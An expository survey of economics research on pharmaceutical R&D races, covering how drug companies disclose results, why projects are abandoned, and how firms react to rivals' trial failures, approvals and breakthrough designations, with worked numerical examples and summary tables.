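In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) ask when a leader should announce that it has applied for a patent. If a follower's chance of success is p, news of the leader's success raises it to p + τ(1 − p), where τ measures how correlated the two firms' research outcomes are, from 0 to 1. In the running example, p is 0.20 and τ is 0.375, so the follower's chance rises to 0.50. A follower with 150 left to spend and a prize of 400 needs a chance of success of at least 0.375, so with p at 0.20 it should continue after the news if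 τ is above about 0.22.

A leader gains by announcing its success when τ is low, because the news discourages the follower, and by staying silent when τ is high enough that the news would encourage the follower. The choice also depends on how the two firms compete for customers in the meantime.

To test the model, Angenendt and Ganglmair collected 1,797 press releases in which American firms announced patent applications between 2015 and 2021. Industries whose firms described their products in similar terms were less likely to have any such announcements, as the model predicts. But firms with similar products are also closer competitors, so learning may not fully explain the pattern.

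### Learning how as well as whether

Angenendt and Ganglmair assume that an announcement reveals that a technology exists but not how it works. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that announces its solution also shares it with its rival, which can then start on the second stage at once. Learning how a rival's solution works can keep a trailing firm in the race even if its estimate of the technology doesn't change. If a rival's published trial showed the company in the example how to run its own trial for 100 instead of 150, then with a 50% chance of success it would break even at a prize of 200 instead of 300.

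A firm may hide a partial success to protect its know-how. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to its rival, which speeds up both firms. Both firms prefer secrecy if the prize for finishing first is very large and a firm that keeps its discovery secret can probably go on using it after a rival patents it.

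Kim and Poggi also show how a firm may change course when it learns of a rival's breakthrough. Suppose the old technology takes four years on average to produce a product, while the new one takes two years to discover and one more to produce the product. Both firms do best to search for the new technology until one finds it. The other would then win about 17% of the time if it kept searching and 20% if it returned to the old technology, so it gives up the search but stays in the race. Both firms knew from the start that the new technology could work, so the trailing firm learned only that it was behind.

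## How researchers find out why projects end

A company may drop a drug after a rival's approval because the rival has taken its market, because its own results were poor, or because it wants the money for another project. The company's announcement rarely makes clear which reason applies. Researchers therefore look at the reasons firms gave and also compare the dates when projects ended with the dates of rivals' news.

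### The records

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, opened in 2000. Sponsors must register most trials from Phase II onwards, but not Phase I trials. Since 2007, a sponsor that stops a trial early has been able to explain why in a text field of up to 160 characters. The field is optional, as Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015) point out in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*. The registry labels a trial "withdrawn" if it ended before enrolling anyone and "terminated" if it stopped early and will not resume. It does not record whether the company has given up on the drug.

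Three commercial databases, Pharmaprojects, Cortellis and AdisInsight, follow drugs instead of trials. Their publishers compile each drug's history from sources such as press releases, patents, financial filings and trial registries. Cortellis covers more than 70,000 drug candidates, according to *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026). The database also links each milestone to the document that disclosed it, so a researcher can tell when competitors could have learned of it.

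Records based on company documents are weakest for early projects, because a company doesn't have to tell anyone about a molecule it drops in the laboratory. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics*, a study based mainly on quarterly and annual reports, includes only two drugs that were abandoned before human trials. For 52 of the 92 drugs in its database, the companies gave no reason for stopping.

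### The reasons firms give

In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024), Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues trained a language model on several thousand hand-sorted explanations from the registry of why trials stopped, then used it to classify 28,561 stopped trials. Williams and colleagues hand-sorted 905 terminated trials that had results in the registry. In *Pharma's 'Failure for Business' Plan* (2019), the consultants Rea and Pollozi counted Phase III trials that stopped between 2008 and 2017.

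In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016), Carpenter, Lauffenburger and colleagues followed 640 drugs that entered their final trials between 1998 and 2008. They searched regulatory filings, investor calls and analysts' reports to find out why 344 of the drugs had failed.

| Tally | What it counts | Weak or negative results | Safety | Too few patients | Business reasons |
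|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Stopped trials, all phases | 8% | 3% | 37% | – |
| Williams and colleagues | Terminated trials with posted results | 21%, including safety | – | 39% | 9% |
| Rea and Pollozi | Phase III trials with a stated reason | 27% | Under 14% | 33% | 12% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Failed late-stage drugs | 57% | 17% | – | 22% |

The 12% is 51 of 420 trials. Rea and Pollozi's business category includes giving priority to another drug in the pipeline, but also leaving a field of medicine or expecting too little profit. Another 350 trials had an unspecified or "other" reason. With those included, the share would be between 7%, if none of them stopped for business reasons, and 52%, if all of them did.

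None of these tallies has a category for a rival's success. The closest is a group of 51 trials, or 6%, that Williams and colleagues attribute to outside information, such as results from other trials, competing trials or a change in standard treatment. The language model was also less reliable at recognising trials that stopped because of another study, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 for trials that had too few patients.

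Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells software for analysing drug development, ranks the reasons differently. In its study of 3,180 Phase II and III trials that ended early between 2013 and 2023, business and strategic reasons were the most common, and the termination rate rose from 11% to 22%. Its business and strategic category includes mergers and changes of priority, so a broader definition may explain some of the difference.

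### What a "business decision" can hide

Exscientia, a British company that uses AI to design drugs, stopped a trial of a cancer drug called EXS-21546. Its modelling suggested that the drug would have difficulty reaching a suitable therapeutic index, the margin between a dose that works and a dose that harms. But the chief executive called stopping the trial "a strategic decision" to favour two other cancer drugs, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Both explanations can be true, since a company choosing which drugs to favour would naturally cut one with poor prospects.

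Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found signs that this is common. A drug is more likely to succeed if genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Trials that stopped for business reasons or lack of patients had this support less often than other trials, which would not be expected if the decisions to stop had nothing to do with the science. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which was unrelated to the science, showed no such gap. The researchers conclude that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they reported.

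A project listed as ending for a scientific reason may also have ended for a commercial one. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review, lists the cancer drug Thymitaq among drugs abandoned over efficacy. Its developer, Agouron Pharmaceuticals, had found it "clearly active" but "not sufficiently superior to alternative therapies to justify the required investment". The same results might have justified the investment if competing drugs had been weaker.

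Recruitment problems, the largest category of reasons for ending trials, may also result from competition. Rea and Pollozi suggest that a trial may struggle to find patients because the disease already has adequate treatments, or because the control group would be at a disadvantage. A rival's approval can create both problems, so counting only the firms that blame a competitor would understate how often rivals contribute to a project's end.

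### Gaps and biases in the data

When a company stops mentioning a project, a database may eventually list it as "no development reported". Suppose a rival wins approval in March 2020, a company quietly stops work in June, and the database changes the project's status in 2022. A researcher who counts only announced terminations will miss the exit, and one who uses the database's date will date it about two years late. Counting every project that companies stop mentioning as abandoned would also be wrong, because some are only paused.

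Asking the people involved may not reveal why a project ended. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* counts 57 trials as discontinued, including 29 whose status was "unknown". The researchers found e-mail addresses for lead authors on 24 trials with no stated reason, and two replied.

Late reporting makes it hard to tell a failed project from a slow one. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies took an average of 14 months to report a Phase II result, when they reported it at all. Among trials from 2010 to 2016, companies reported 85% of successes within two years but only 60% of failures. After the FDA tightened the rules in 2017, these shares rose to 92% and 75%.

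The same rule may have slowed research down. The median length of a Phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, while trials by non-commercial sponsors slowed much less. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from one another's results. If so, drug companies have more reason to wait than Krieger supposed, and a project that shows no activity while a rival's result is pending may not have been abandoned.

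A rival's approval makes firms less open. In *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, Kao (2022) studied approvals under priority review, a faster procedure for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment. After such an approval, companies that started trials in the same disease were 5.3 percentage points less likely to post their results within two years of finishing, a 13% fall from the average rate of 41%. The fall was about as large for projects that advanced as for those that ended, so firms were not just hiding failures.

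To tell whether a trailing firm quit because of a rival's approval or because of its own trial results, researchers need those results, but some are never reported. The missing results may come disproportionately from firms discouraged by a rival's success. In *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, Capkun and Wang suggest that a company that abandons a drug because of what its peers have disclosed may not take the time to report its own trial.

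Researchers can also mistake a stopped trial for an abandoned project. In the table above, weak or negative results account for 8% of stopped trials but 57% of failed drugs. Companies drop many disappointing drugs after completing their trials. Krieger found that only a small fraction of announced project terminations followed a trial that had stopped early. A company can also stop one trial for lack of patients and begin another with the same drug. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that China's registry uses "terminated" for trials that may start again.

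Cunningham and colleagues combine Pharmaprojects with Trialtrove, a database of individual trials, and link each trial to the main drug it tests.

Some projects are still running when the data end, and counting them as survivors makes abandonment look too rare. Suppose a researcher follows 100 projects and 10 end in their first year. Another 40 started late, so the data stop after their first year. Of the 50 still under observation, 5 end in the second year. Dividing the 15 projects that ended by the original 100 gives 15%. But the hazard rate, the share of projects still under observation that end in a given year, was 10% in both years. The chance that a project ends within two years is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

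This method assumes that projects that can no longer be tracked are otherwise like the rest. The assumption fails when a database still lists an abandoned project as active, because the project is then counted as surviving. A project can also leave Phase II by advancing to Phase III, so Aryal and colleagues use a competing-risks model, which treats success and discontinuation as separate ways for a stage to end.

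The same event may affect every firm in a field at once. A scientific discovery could help one company win approval and also encourage the others to continue, which Rao argues would make a rival's success look less discouraging than it is. If several drugs with the same target fail within a few months, it can look as if the companies are learning from one another, when each may be reacting to its own trial. Krieger therefore repeated the analysis on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own.

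Researchers also look for news whose timing firms could not predict. In Kao's data, priority reviews took 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74, so rivals could not know exactly when an approval would come. They could still guess the outcome, and if a firm quits in anticipation, as Terns did before resmetirom's approval, the measured response to the approval is too small.

### Separating discouragement from learning

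Krieger first sorts rivals by whether they share a project's market, its technology or both. The response to a rival's success should mainly reflect discouragement if the rival targets the same disease with a different technology, and learning if it targets a different disease with the same technology.

Researchers then compare the hazard rate of abandonment before and after the news. Suppose 5% of active projects end each quarter before a rival's approval and 8% afterwards. Among similar projects with no such news, the rate rises from 5% to 6% over the same period. The estimated effect of the approval is (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2 percentage points. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a shortage of investment.

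The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the news. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the news. They must also allow for the age of each project, since a company is more likely to stop a project when a trial ends than just after it begins.

News also reaches different projects at different times, which complicates the comparison. Projects that the news hasn't yet reached make a suitable comparison group, but those it has already reached may still be affected by it. Kao checked for this by grouping diseases by the year of their first such approval, estimating the effect separately for each group, and averaging the results.

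The table shows how each force should change the rate of abandonment. When a rival fails, the discouragement effect reverses because the remaining firms have more to win.

| Rival's project | Rival succeeds: discouragement | Rival succeeds: learning | Rival fails: discouragement | Rival fails: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | Rises | Falls most | Falls | Rises most |
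| Same market, different technology | Rises | No change | Falls | No change |
| Different market, same technology | No change | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Different market, different technology | No change | No change | No change | No change |

When a rival shares both a project's market and its technology, competition and learning have opposite effects, so researchers can tell from the change in abandonment only which effect is stronger. Krieger applied this design to rivals' failures and found that learning usually had the stronger effect. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh use breakthrough therapy designations to study the response to rivals' successes.

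The effect for rivals that share both the market and the technology isn't the sum of the effects for rivals that share only one. Learning from a rival with the same technology should be stronger when it also shares the market, because results in the same disease are more informative.

The "no change" entries are also approximations. Drugs with different mechanisms can share some risk, as the Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid do. Every company working on MASH also learned from resmetirom's approval what kind of evidence the FDA would accept, whatever mechanism its own drug used. If such learning keeps some firms in the race, a comparison of same-market rivals with different technologies will understate discouragement.

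## What firms do when a rival fails

When a rival's drug fails, the remaining firms have one fewer competitor, but those using the same technology also have more reason to doubt it. A firm that quits after such a failure, despite having less competition, has probably learned something discouraging about the technology. After a rival's success, learning would lead firms to carry on, and it is hard to tell a firm that carries on because of the news from one that ignored it. Failures are also more common than successes and easier to date, because, as Krieger notes, good results may become public over several announcements.

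### Krieger's study of Phase II projects

Krieger followed 10,639 Phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, involving 6,183 drugs and 325 groups of diseases. He counted a rival drug as a failure when its developer stopped work on it in Phase II or III. He excluded failures that came after a drug with the same mechanism had reached the market for the same disease, since these would reveal little about a technology that already worked. He then compared the rate of abandonment in the two quarters after news of a failure with the rate among projects of the same age and disease group without such news.

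Krieger left failures at the FDA review stage out of his data so that his results would reflect only what firms learn from trials. An FDA refusal can also show other firms how strict the regulator is, as well as how good the drug was. Blankshain, Carpenter and Moffitt examined this kind of news in a 2013 working paper, *R&D Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, using the share-price shocks that follow FDA decisions.

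| Failed rival's project | Share of projects that ever had such a rival fail | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | 11% | +109% |
| Same market, different technology | 95% | −5% (not statistically significant) |
| Different market, same technology | 43% | +17% |

When Krieger combined all three kinds of failure, the rate of abandonment barely changed. Most of the failures involved a rival in the same market with a different technology, and these had no clear effect. When he combined only the two kinds of same-technology failure, abandonment rose. He puts the increase at 23%, but his reported coefficient of 0.274 implies about 32% (e^0.274 ≈ 1.32).

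Most firms continued their projects even after the most relevant kind of rival failure. On average, 1.2% of projects ended each quarter. An increase of 109% raises that to about 2.5%, so roughly 5% of projects would end within half a year instead of 2.4%. These figures count only officially discontinued projects. When Krieger also counted projects that no longer had reported updates, the average rate was 4% a quarter, and rivals' failures had much the same effects.

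Abandonment rose most where losing a competitor should have encouraged firms to stay. It rose by 109%, compared with the roughly 12% expected if the effects of sharing a market and sharing a technology simply combined. Krieger's model predicts a gap of this kind because a failure in the same disease is more informative. He also suggests that managers may notice such failures more. Firms reacted to them within six months, whereas the smaller reaction to failures in other diseases lasted longer, which may favour the second explanation.

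In diseases with fewer rival projects than the median, firms were significantly more likely to continue their own projects after a rival with a different technology failed. The same was true in diseases with few approved drugs. In crowded fields, such a failure made no clear difference.

Firms also reacted less when they could expect more evidence soon. A same-technology failure in another disease raised abandonment by about 88% if few other projects were still testing the technology, but by only about 16% if many were. When many were, firms may have been waiting for the other projects' results, or may have taken the other developers' persistence as a good sign. Firms with projects in Phase III did not react to rivals' Phase II failures, as the model predicts for firms that already have plenty of evidence of their own.

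Whether a firm was behind the failed rival made little difference to how strongly it reacted. Firms that had entered Phase II before the rival reacted at least as strongly as those that had entered after it.

### Did the projects fail for the same reason?

To check that firms weren't just reacting to their own trial results, Krieger repeated the analysis on young projects. The median Phase II trial lasts ten quarters, so a firm six or eight quarters into Phase II probably doesn't have its final results yet. Among these projects, a rival's failure in the same market and technology still roughly doubled the abandonment rate. The effect of a failure with the same technology in another disease was about as large as before in most of these samples, but it was no longer statistically significant.

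The results also held when Krieger left out projects whose own trials ended around the time of the news, and projects that shared a mechanism with any approved drug. Abandonment had not risen in the three quarters before the news, as it might have if a problem common to the whole field had been emerging gradually. Some of the remaining projects may still have been abandoned because of a shared problem, since a firm can discover side effects before its trial ends. But such cases would have to be very common to explain why abandonment doubled among projects still waiting for results.

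To estimate how much spending these reactions affected, Krieger simulated what would have happened if firms had ignored same-technology failures. They would have ended 129 fewer projects, about 5% of the total, and kept projects running for an extra 1,683 quarters altogether. At $13 million for a ten-quarter trial, that comes to about $2.2 billion over 18 years, which is small for the industry. The estimate depends on firms starting the same projects either way, which is doubtful, since projects with many same-technology competitors were more likely to end at any given time, and Krieger thinks firms take on riskier projects when they expect to learn from others.

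### What changed when firms had to publish results

Before 2007, American drug companies could usually see that a rival had started or stopped a trial, but often not the detailed results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to publish them. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how firms responded, using 6,537 drug projects between 2002 and 2012.

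The share of projects suspended each year rose from 5% before the law to 14% after it. Allowing for differences between projects, such as their age, reduces the increase to 4.7 percentage points. The financial crisis, which began soon after the law, may also have contributed. Hsu and colleagues counted a project as suspended if it had gone four or five years without an update, so some firms may have quit long before their projects were counted.

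To isolate the law's effect, Hsu and colleagues compared diseases by the share of trials that companies ran. Leading medical journals had required researchers to register their trials since 2004, so they expected the new law to add less information about diseases that academics already studied heavily, and most about diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials. Suspensions did rise more in the latter, but the difference was small. Where the share of company-run trials was 20 percentage points higher, the yearly suspension rate rose by an extra half a percentage point, compared with an average rate of 11%.

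Firms also began to respond differently to each other's suspensions. Before the law, a firm was about 2.4 percentage points less likely to suspend a project if one competitor in the same disease and phase had suspended one the year before than if none had. After the law, this effect disappeared overall, but firms with a weak record of advancing drugs went from being about 5.3 points less likely to suspend a project to about 1.5 points more likely.

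Hsu and colleagues conclude that learning now outweighs competition, but their figures suggest only that the two roughly cancel out for the average firm. Learning seems to be stronger only among the weaker firms. They grouped competitors by disease rather than by mechanism, so their average combines failures that were informative with failures that mainly left more customers for other firms. That may be why they found nothing close to the doubling in Krieger's data.

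Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) found in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?* that firms were more likely to abandon trials already under way when more of their peers had disclosed results from closely related trials. Those results could be good or bad. HEC Paris' *What Influences Pharmaceutical Companies to Disclose Clinical Trial Results... Or Not?*, an article drawing on an interview with Capkun, suggests that the firms may have seen a crowded market, or that unfavourable results may have shaken their confidence in the whole field. The finding shows that firms react to one another's results, but it can't separate discouragement from learning.

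### Slowing down to see what happens

A firm that expects a rival's result soon can delay its own spending until it sees that result. Cunningham and colleagues model two firms that can each run a trial now or later. If their drugs are likely to succeed or fail together, each firm would prefer the other to go first, and the firm that waited should go ahead if its rival succeeds. Each firm can also prefer to wait when the drugs are technically unrelated but the market has room for only one, and then the firm that waited should go ahead if its rival fails. In both cases, waiting is more attractive when the rival is more likely to publish its result.

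After the FDA tightened its disclosure rules in 2017, companies' Phase II trials took longer. Firms also became slower to begin the next trial. The share of Phase I trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70% to less than 50%. Phase II cancer trials expanded more slowly as well, and their average number of active sites two years after starting fell from about eight to fewer than four.

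Rising costs or new trial methods could also have slowed research, so Cunningham and colleagues tested whether firms slowed most when they had results to wait for. They counted the drugs with the same mechanism that had completed a Phase II trial but not yet reported the result. For cancer trials that began in 2017 or later, doubling this number reduced the chance of finishing in a given month by about 0.35 percentage points, from an average of 1.8%. For earlier trials, pending results had no clear effect. A general rise in costs does not easily explain this pattern.

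### From failures to successes

If a rival's failure makes a firm less confident in a shared technology, a success should make it more confident. Cunningham and colleagues tested both effects by measuring how other firms' Phase II results affected the chance that a company would start a new Phase II trial of its own drug in a given month. The table shows how many percentage points that chance changes when the number of successes or failures rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the number usually varies.

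| Other firms' drugs | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Same therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |

All four changes are in the direction expected from learning and competition. The evidence for learning from successes is more robust because it held when the researchers compared months within the same year for each drug, whereas both effects in the second row disappeared.

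Phase III results had the opposite effect. More Phase III successes with the same mechanism reduced the chance of a new Phase II trial by 2.2 percentage points, and more failures raised it by 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that firms learn mostly from Phase II, so a Phase III success mainly means that a strong competitor is about to arrive. If so, an approval could discourage even firms that share the winner's technology. But Krieger found no significant difference between firms' reactions to rivals' Phase II and Phase III failures. The two results are hard to reconcile, although Cunningham and colleagues looked at starting trials and Krieger at ending projects.

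Hsu and colleagues found no significant response when competitors working on the same disease advanced to the next phase, with one exception. After 2007, firms suspended more projects when the advancing competitors had weak records, perhaps because nobody had expected them to succeed.

Even if companies learn from both rivals' failures and successes, competition may change their decisions only when a rival succeeds. Suppose the company in the earlier example has a rival that treats the same disease with a different technology. If the rival fails, continuing is worth $50 million, but the company would have continued anyway, because continuing was worth $26 million before the result. If the rival succeeds, continuing is worth −$70 million, and the company should stop.

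A researcher who studied only rivals' failures would see no effect of competition on this company, even though it would quit if a rival succeeded. When a rival that was unlikely to reach the market fails, a firm's prospects don't improve much, and the improvement can save only a project that the firm was about to drop. Krieger's finding that same-market failures had no average effect is therefore weak evidence that firms would ignore a same-market success.

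A success can also change a firm's view of a shared technology more than a failure does, as it did in the example, but only if the success is a surprise. Krieger studied technologies before they had produced an approved drug for the disease in question, when firms had the most to learn. By the time a rival wins approval, its competitors have often seen its Phase II and Phase III results and revised their estimates, but the rival has not yet taken any of their customers.

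## What firms do when a rival succeeds

One rival's success rarely seems to drive out firms already in late-stage trials. It does more to deter other firms from starting those trials. For projects in mid-stage trials, the response depends on how many companies are working on the disease and whether the project uses the same technology as the winner's. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, Rao's of drug launches and Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's of breakthrough therapy designations. Neither directly tests the effect of a first-in-class approval.

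### Launched rivals and Phase III decisions

Rao followed the 15 largest drug companies by sales in 294 disease markets from 1995 to 2008. Each year, a company outside Phase III could enter or stay out, and a company in Phase III could continue, file for approval or quit. Rao estimated how these decisions varied with the number of competitors that had launched a drug for the same disease, allowing for fixed differences between markets, companies and years. An appendix repeats the analysis for companies of all sizes, in 513 markets.

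In the table, a negative coefficient means companies were less likely to continue or enter. The t-statistics in brackets measure how clearly each estimate differs from zero, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as statistically significant.

| Competitors with a launched drug | Continuing in Phase III: largest 15 | Continuing in Phase III: all companies | Entering Phase III: largest 15 | Entering Phase III: all companies |
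|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 (−0.49) | 0.15 (0.33) | −2.27 (−7.48) | −1.90 (−7.75) |
| 2 | −1.41 (−1.59) | −0.51 (−0.79) | −2.97 (−6.64) | −2.39 (−6.35) |
| 3 | −2.15 (−1.99) | −0.69 (−0.84) | −2.57 (−3.88) | −2.91 (−5.67) |
| 4 | −4.80 (−2.73) | −1.75 (−1.57) | −4.06 (−3.96) | −4.39 (−4.53) |

One launched competitor had no clear effect on whether companies already in Phase III quit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. The large companies quit in only 5% of the years they spent in Phase III, or about 150 times. If the coefficients come from a logit model, as Rao's later estimates do, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a launch cutting the odds of quitting by more than half to a launch multiplying them by more than four.

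The estimate for all companies is somewhat more precise, and a rival's launch at most roughly doubles the odds of quitting. If 5% of companies would otherwise quit in a year, at most about 10% would quit after a launch.

Three or four launched competitors made large companies significantly less likely to continue. But only ten of the 294 markets had three or more launches, and neither effect was significant when Rao included all companies.

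A single launch was much more clearly associated with entry. Under the same logit assumption, a large company's odds of entering Phase III were about 90% lower with one launch, which would take the average 15% chance of entering in a given year down to about 2%.

A rival's launch should do more to deter companies from starting Phase III than to make them quit partway through, because a company partway through has less left to spend. At the industry's recent success rates, a drug entering Phase III has about a 50% chance of reaching the market. If the phase costs $150 million, a company needs a prize of at least $300 million to start it. Once it has spent half the money, it needs a prize of only $150 million to continue. A launch that cut the prize to $250 million would therefore stop companies from starting Phase III, but a company halfway through would continue.

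However, Rao's figures may overstate how much a launch deters entry. A company can enter a market only once, and the most interested companies probably enter early. By the time one of them launches a drug, many of the companies that haven't entered may never have wanted to. Entry also fell after a competitor quit or the FDA rejected its drug, although either event left more to win. Rao suggests that companies may have learned from competitors' exits that research on the disease was difficult, or interest in particular markets may have been changing for other reasons.

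The result also depends on comparing each market with itself over time. Without that comparison, an estimate for 125 markets showed that companies were more likely to enter when one competitor had launched a drug, presumably because attractive markets draw many companies. Still, Cunningham and colleagues found that firms start fewer Phase II trials after drugs with the same mechanism succeed in Phase III, which also suggests that some of the deterrence is real.

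### Using FDA decisions as chance events

A promising market may lead companies both to launch drugs and to continue projects, even if a rival's launch has no effect on those projects. To better isolate the effect of a rival's success, Rao compared companies whose competitor's drug the FDA approved with those whose competitor's drug it rejected. If the outcome of a review depends largely on chance, the two groups should otherwise be similar.

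The results were broadly what one would expect from competition. Large companies with drugs in Phase III were significantly more likely to continue development after the FDA rejected a competitor's drug, and significantly less likely to continue once three or more competitors had launched theirs.

The FDA approved 26.2% of pending applications each year and rejected only 2.3%, which comes to about 150 approvals and 13 rejections in Rao's main sample. With so few rejections, the estimates for launches mostly compare a market before and after an approval, and much else can change in that time. Rao concedes that the result is at best a correlation, because companies file when they expect to succeed.

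Rao also grouped competitors by disease rather than by mechanism. If a launch encouraged companies using the same mechanism and discouraged the rest, the two responses could cancel out and look like no response.

Rao cites a count by Recap, a data company, of 66 drugs that biotechnology companies abandoned in Phase III. For only 12% of them, about eight drugs, the companies' stated reasons fell under "pipeline prioritization", a category that includes competition and market size. As with other stated reasons, this could understate the role of rivals.

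### How much competition costs in Rao's model

Rao built a model of the whole race to account for companies anticipating one another's decisions. In the model, a company that launches a drug earns π + δN a year, where N is the number of competitors that have also launched. Rao set π, the profit without competitors, to 1 and estimated δ from companies' decisions to continue or quit. The estimate was −1.26 in about three quarters of the markets and −0.80 in the rest.

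Taken literally, the estimate implies that one launched competitor would turn a yearly profit of 1 into a loss of 0.26 in most markets. A company would be unlikely to keep selling a drug at a loss, so the estimate can't be an accurate measure of lost profit. It shows that the model fits companies' decisions only if competition has a very strong effect.

Rao used the model to simulate faster FDA drug reviews. The chance that an application would still be pending after another year fell from 71.6% to 31.6%. This raised the value of filing by 19% for a company whose competitors were far from launching. If one competitor had already filed, the value fell by 25%, because the competitor would also reach the market sooner. Rao concluded in the 2015 working paper that faster approval benefits a company only when its competitors are far behind.

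The published version, *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2020), is more favourable. It concludes that faster approval and longer market exclusivity would still intensify competition but could also bring more companies into Phase III. This conclusion is about how many companies would enter, whereas the working paper's was about one company's profits. Companies may be willing to face more competitors if they can start earning sooner or keep earning for longer.

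### Breakthrough designations and Phase II projects

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh studied an earlier kind of success, the breakthrough therapy designation. Companies have been able to apply for one since July 2012, usually before the end of Phase II, and about 35% of applications succeed. They matched 426 designations to a database of 12,038 Phase II projects between 2010 and 2021. They then measured how quickly other companies' projects for the same disease advanced to Phase III, compared with projects of the same age in related diseases that had not yet had a designation.

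Investors seem to have learned something from the designations. Over three trading days, the recipient's shares rose by an average of 2.6% relative to what market movements would predict, while its rivals' shares fell by 0.1%. Rivals with a drug that shared the recipient's technology did about 1.1 percentage points better than other rivals. The rivals' average fall is tiny, but it measures the effect on a whole company, and many of these companies also had projects in other diseases.

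The next table shows how a designation changed the rate at which rivals' projects advanced. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh count a market as more competitive if it had more projects in development than the median market, and a company as highly exposed if the share of its projects in the affected market was above the median.

| Rival projects | All markets | Less competitive markets | More competitive markets |
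|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1% (not significant) | +53% | −23% |
| Different technology | −10% (not significant) | +44% | −35% |
| Same technology | +86% | +136% | +60% |
| Highly exposed companies | −8% (not significant) | +75% | −40% |
| Less exposed companies | +10% (not significant) | +37% | −4% (not significant) |

The average effect was close to zero because firms responded in opposite ways. In less competitive markets, rivals' projects were about 50% more likely to advance after a designation. In more competitive markets they were 23% less likely to advance, or 35% less likely if they used a different technology. About 77% of the affected projects were in the more competitive markets.

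Even the less competitive markets could have dozens of projects, because Garfinkel and Hammoudeh counted everything in development for a disease, including laboratory work. Their estimates imply that a designation encourages rivals when there are fewer than about 120 projects and discourages them when there are more. For rivals with a different technology, the threshold is about 77.

The pattern held when they left out cancer drugs, which received about half of the designations. It also held when they matched each affected project to a similar unaffected one, and when they measured competition by how concentrated sales were. In the five years before a designation, rivals' projects advanced at about the same rate as the comparison projects, so the rivals don't seem to have changed course in anticipation.

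### Why some rivals speed up

When a rival's drug that uses a different technology receives a designation, a company can expect to win less but learns little about its own drug. That would explain why projects using a different technology from the designated drug slowed in crowded markets, but not why they sped up elsewhere. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh see this difference between markets as support for the inverted-U model, in which a firm that has fallen behind gains more by catching up when competition is weak.

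The model supports this only if firms can copy the leader. In the earlier numerical example, a firm's own effort drops from 0.47 to 0.38 when it falls behind, even under the weakest competition. Its total rate of progress rises to 0.68 only because it can also copy. A company with a different drug can't copy the winner's mechanism, but it may learn what evidence the FDA finds convincing or how to design its own trial.

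Projects that shared the winner's technology advanced faster in both kinds of market. The learning effect would produce this result, because the designation is evidence that the shared technology works. Another explanation, from Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, is that companies using the same technology are closer behind the leader and so try harder, as the economist Aamir Hashmi's extension of the inverted-U model predicts. Both explanations predict that these projects will advance, so the average increase can't show which is right.

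Comparing technologies that were in serious doubt before the designation with those that companies already trusted could help tell the explanations apart. If companies were learning, the designation should have a larger effect on projects with the doubtful technologies. The sample may be too small for this test, because only 526 of the affected projects shared a technology with the designated drug, and about 80 of them advanced.

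### A slower advance is not an exit

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh measured advancement to Phase III rather than abandonment. A project that fails to advance in a given quarter may have been abandoned, but its developer may instead have extended the trial, paused it or begun looking for a partner. They also excluded "zombie" projects, so they would miss many projects that were abandoned without an announcement.

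Abandonment can raise the rate of advancement. Suppose a disease has 100 projects in Phase II and 10 normally advance each year. After a rival's designation, companies drop the 30 weakest projects, and 8 of the remaining 70 advance. If dropped projects leave the count, the rate rises from 10% to 11.4%. The increase in the rate of advancement in less competitive markets therefore doesn't prove that fewer firms gave up.

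In the full sample, affected projects were about 68% as likely to advance as the comparison projects in the third year after a designation, but the difference had disappeared by the fourth and fifth years. This timing doesn't show what the companies did either, because they may have postponed Phase III, or the less committed ones may have quit, leaving those that always meant to continue.

A designation improves a rival's prospects but, unlike an approval, doesn't let it sell its drug. Suppose the company in the running example uses a different technology from its rival and must decide now whether to spend the remaining $150 million. With a 20% chance of success, it breaks even at an expected prize of $750 million. Its prize will be $400 million if the FDA approves the rival's drug and $1,000 million otherwise, so it should stop once the rival's chance of approval exceeds about 42%.

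If a designation raised the rival's chance from 20% to 60%, the company should quit at that point. Rao's weak result for companies already in Phase III could partly reflect such exits, which happen before the rival's launch.

### Where companies put their effort instead

In crowded markets, companies with a lot at stake advanced their projects at a rate 40% lower after a rival's designation, and 53% lower if their technology differed from the rival's. Companies with less at stake barely changed course. Specialised companies in crowded markets therefore seem less likely to persist, even though they have fewer alternatives.

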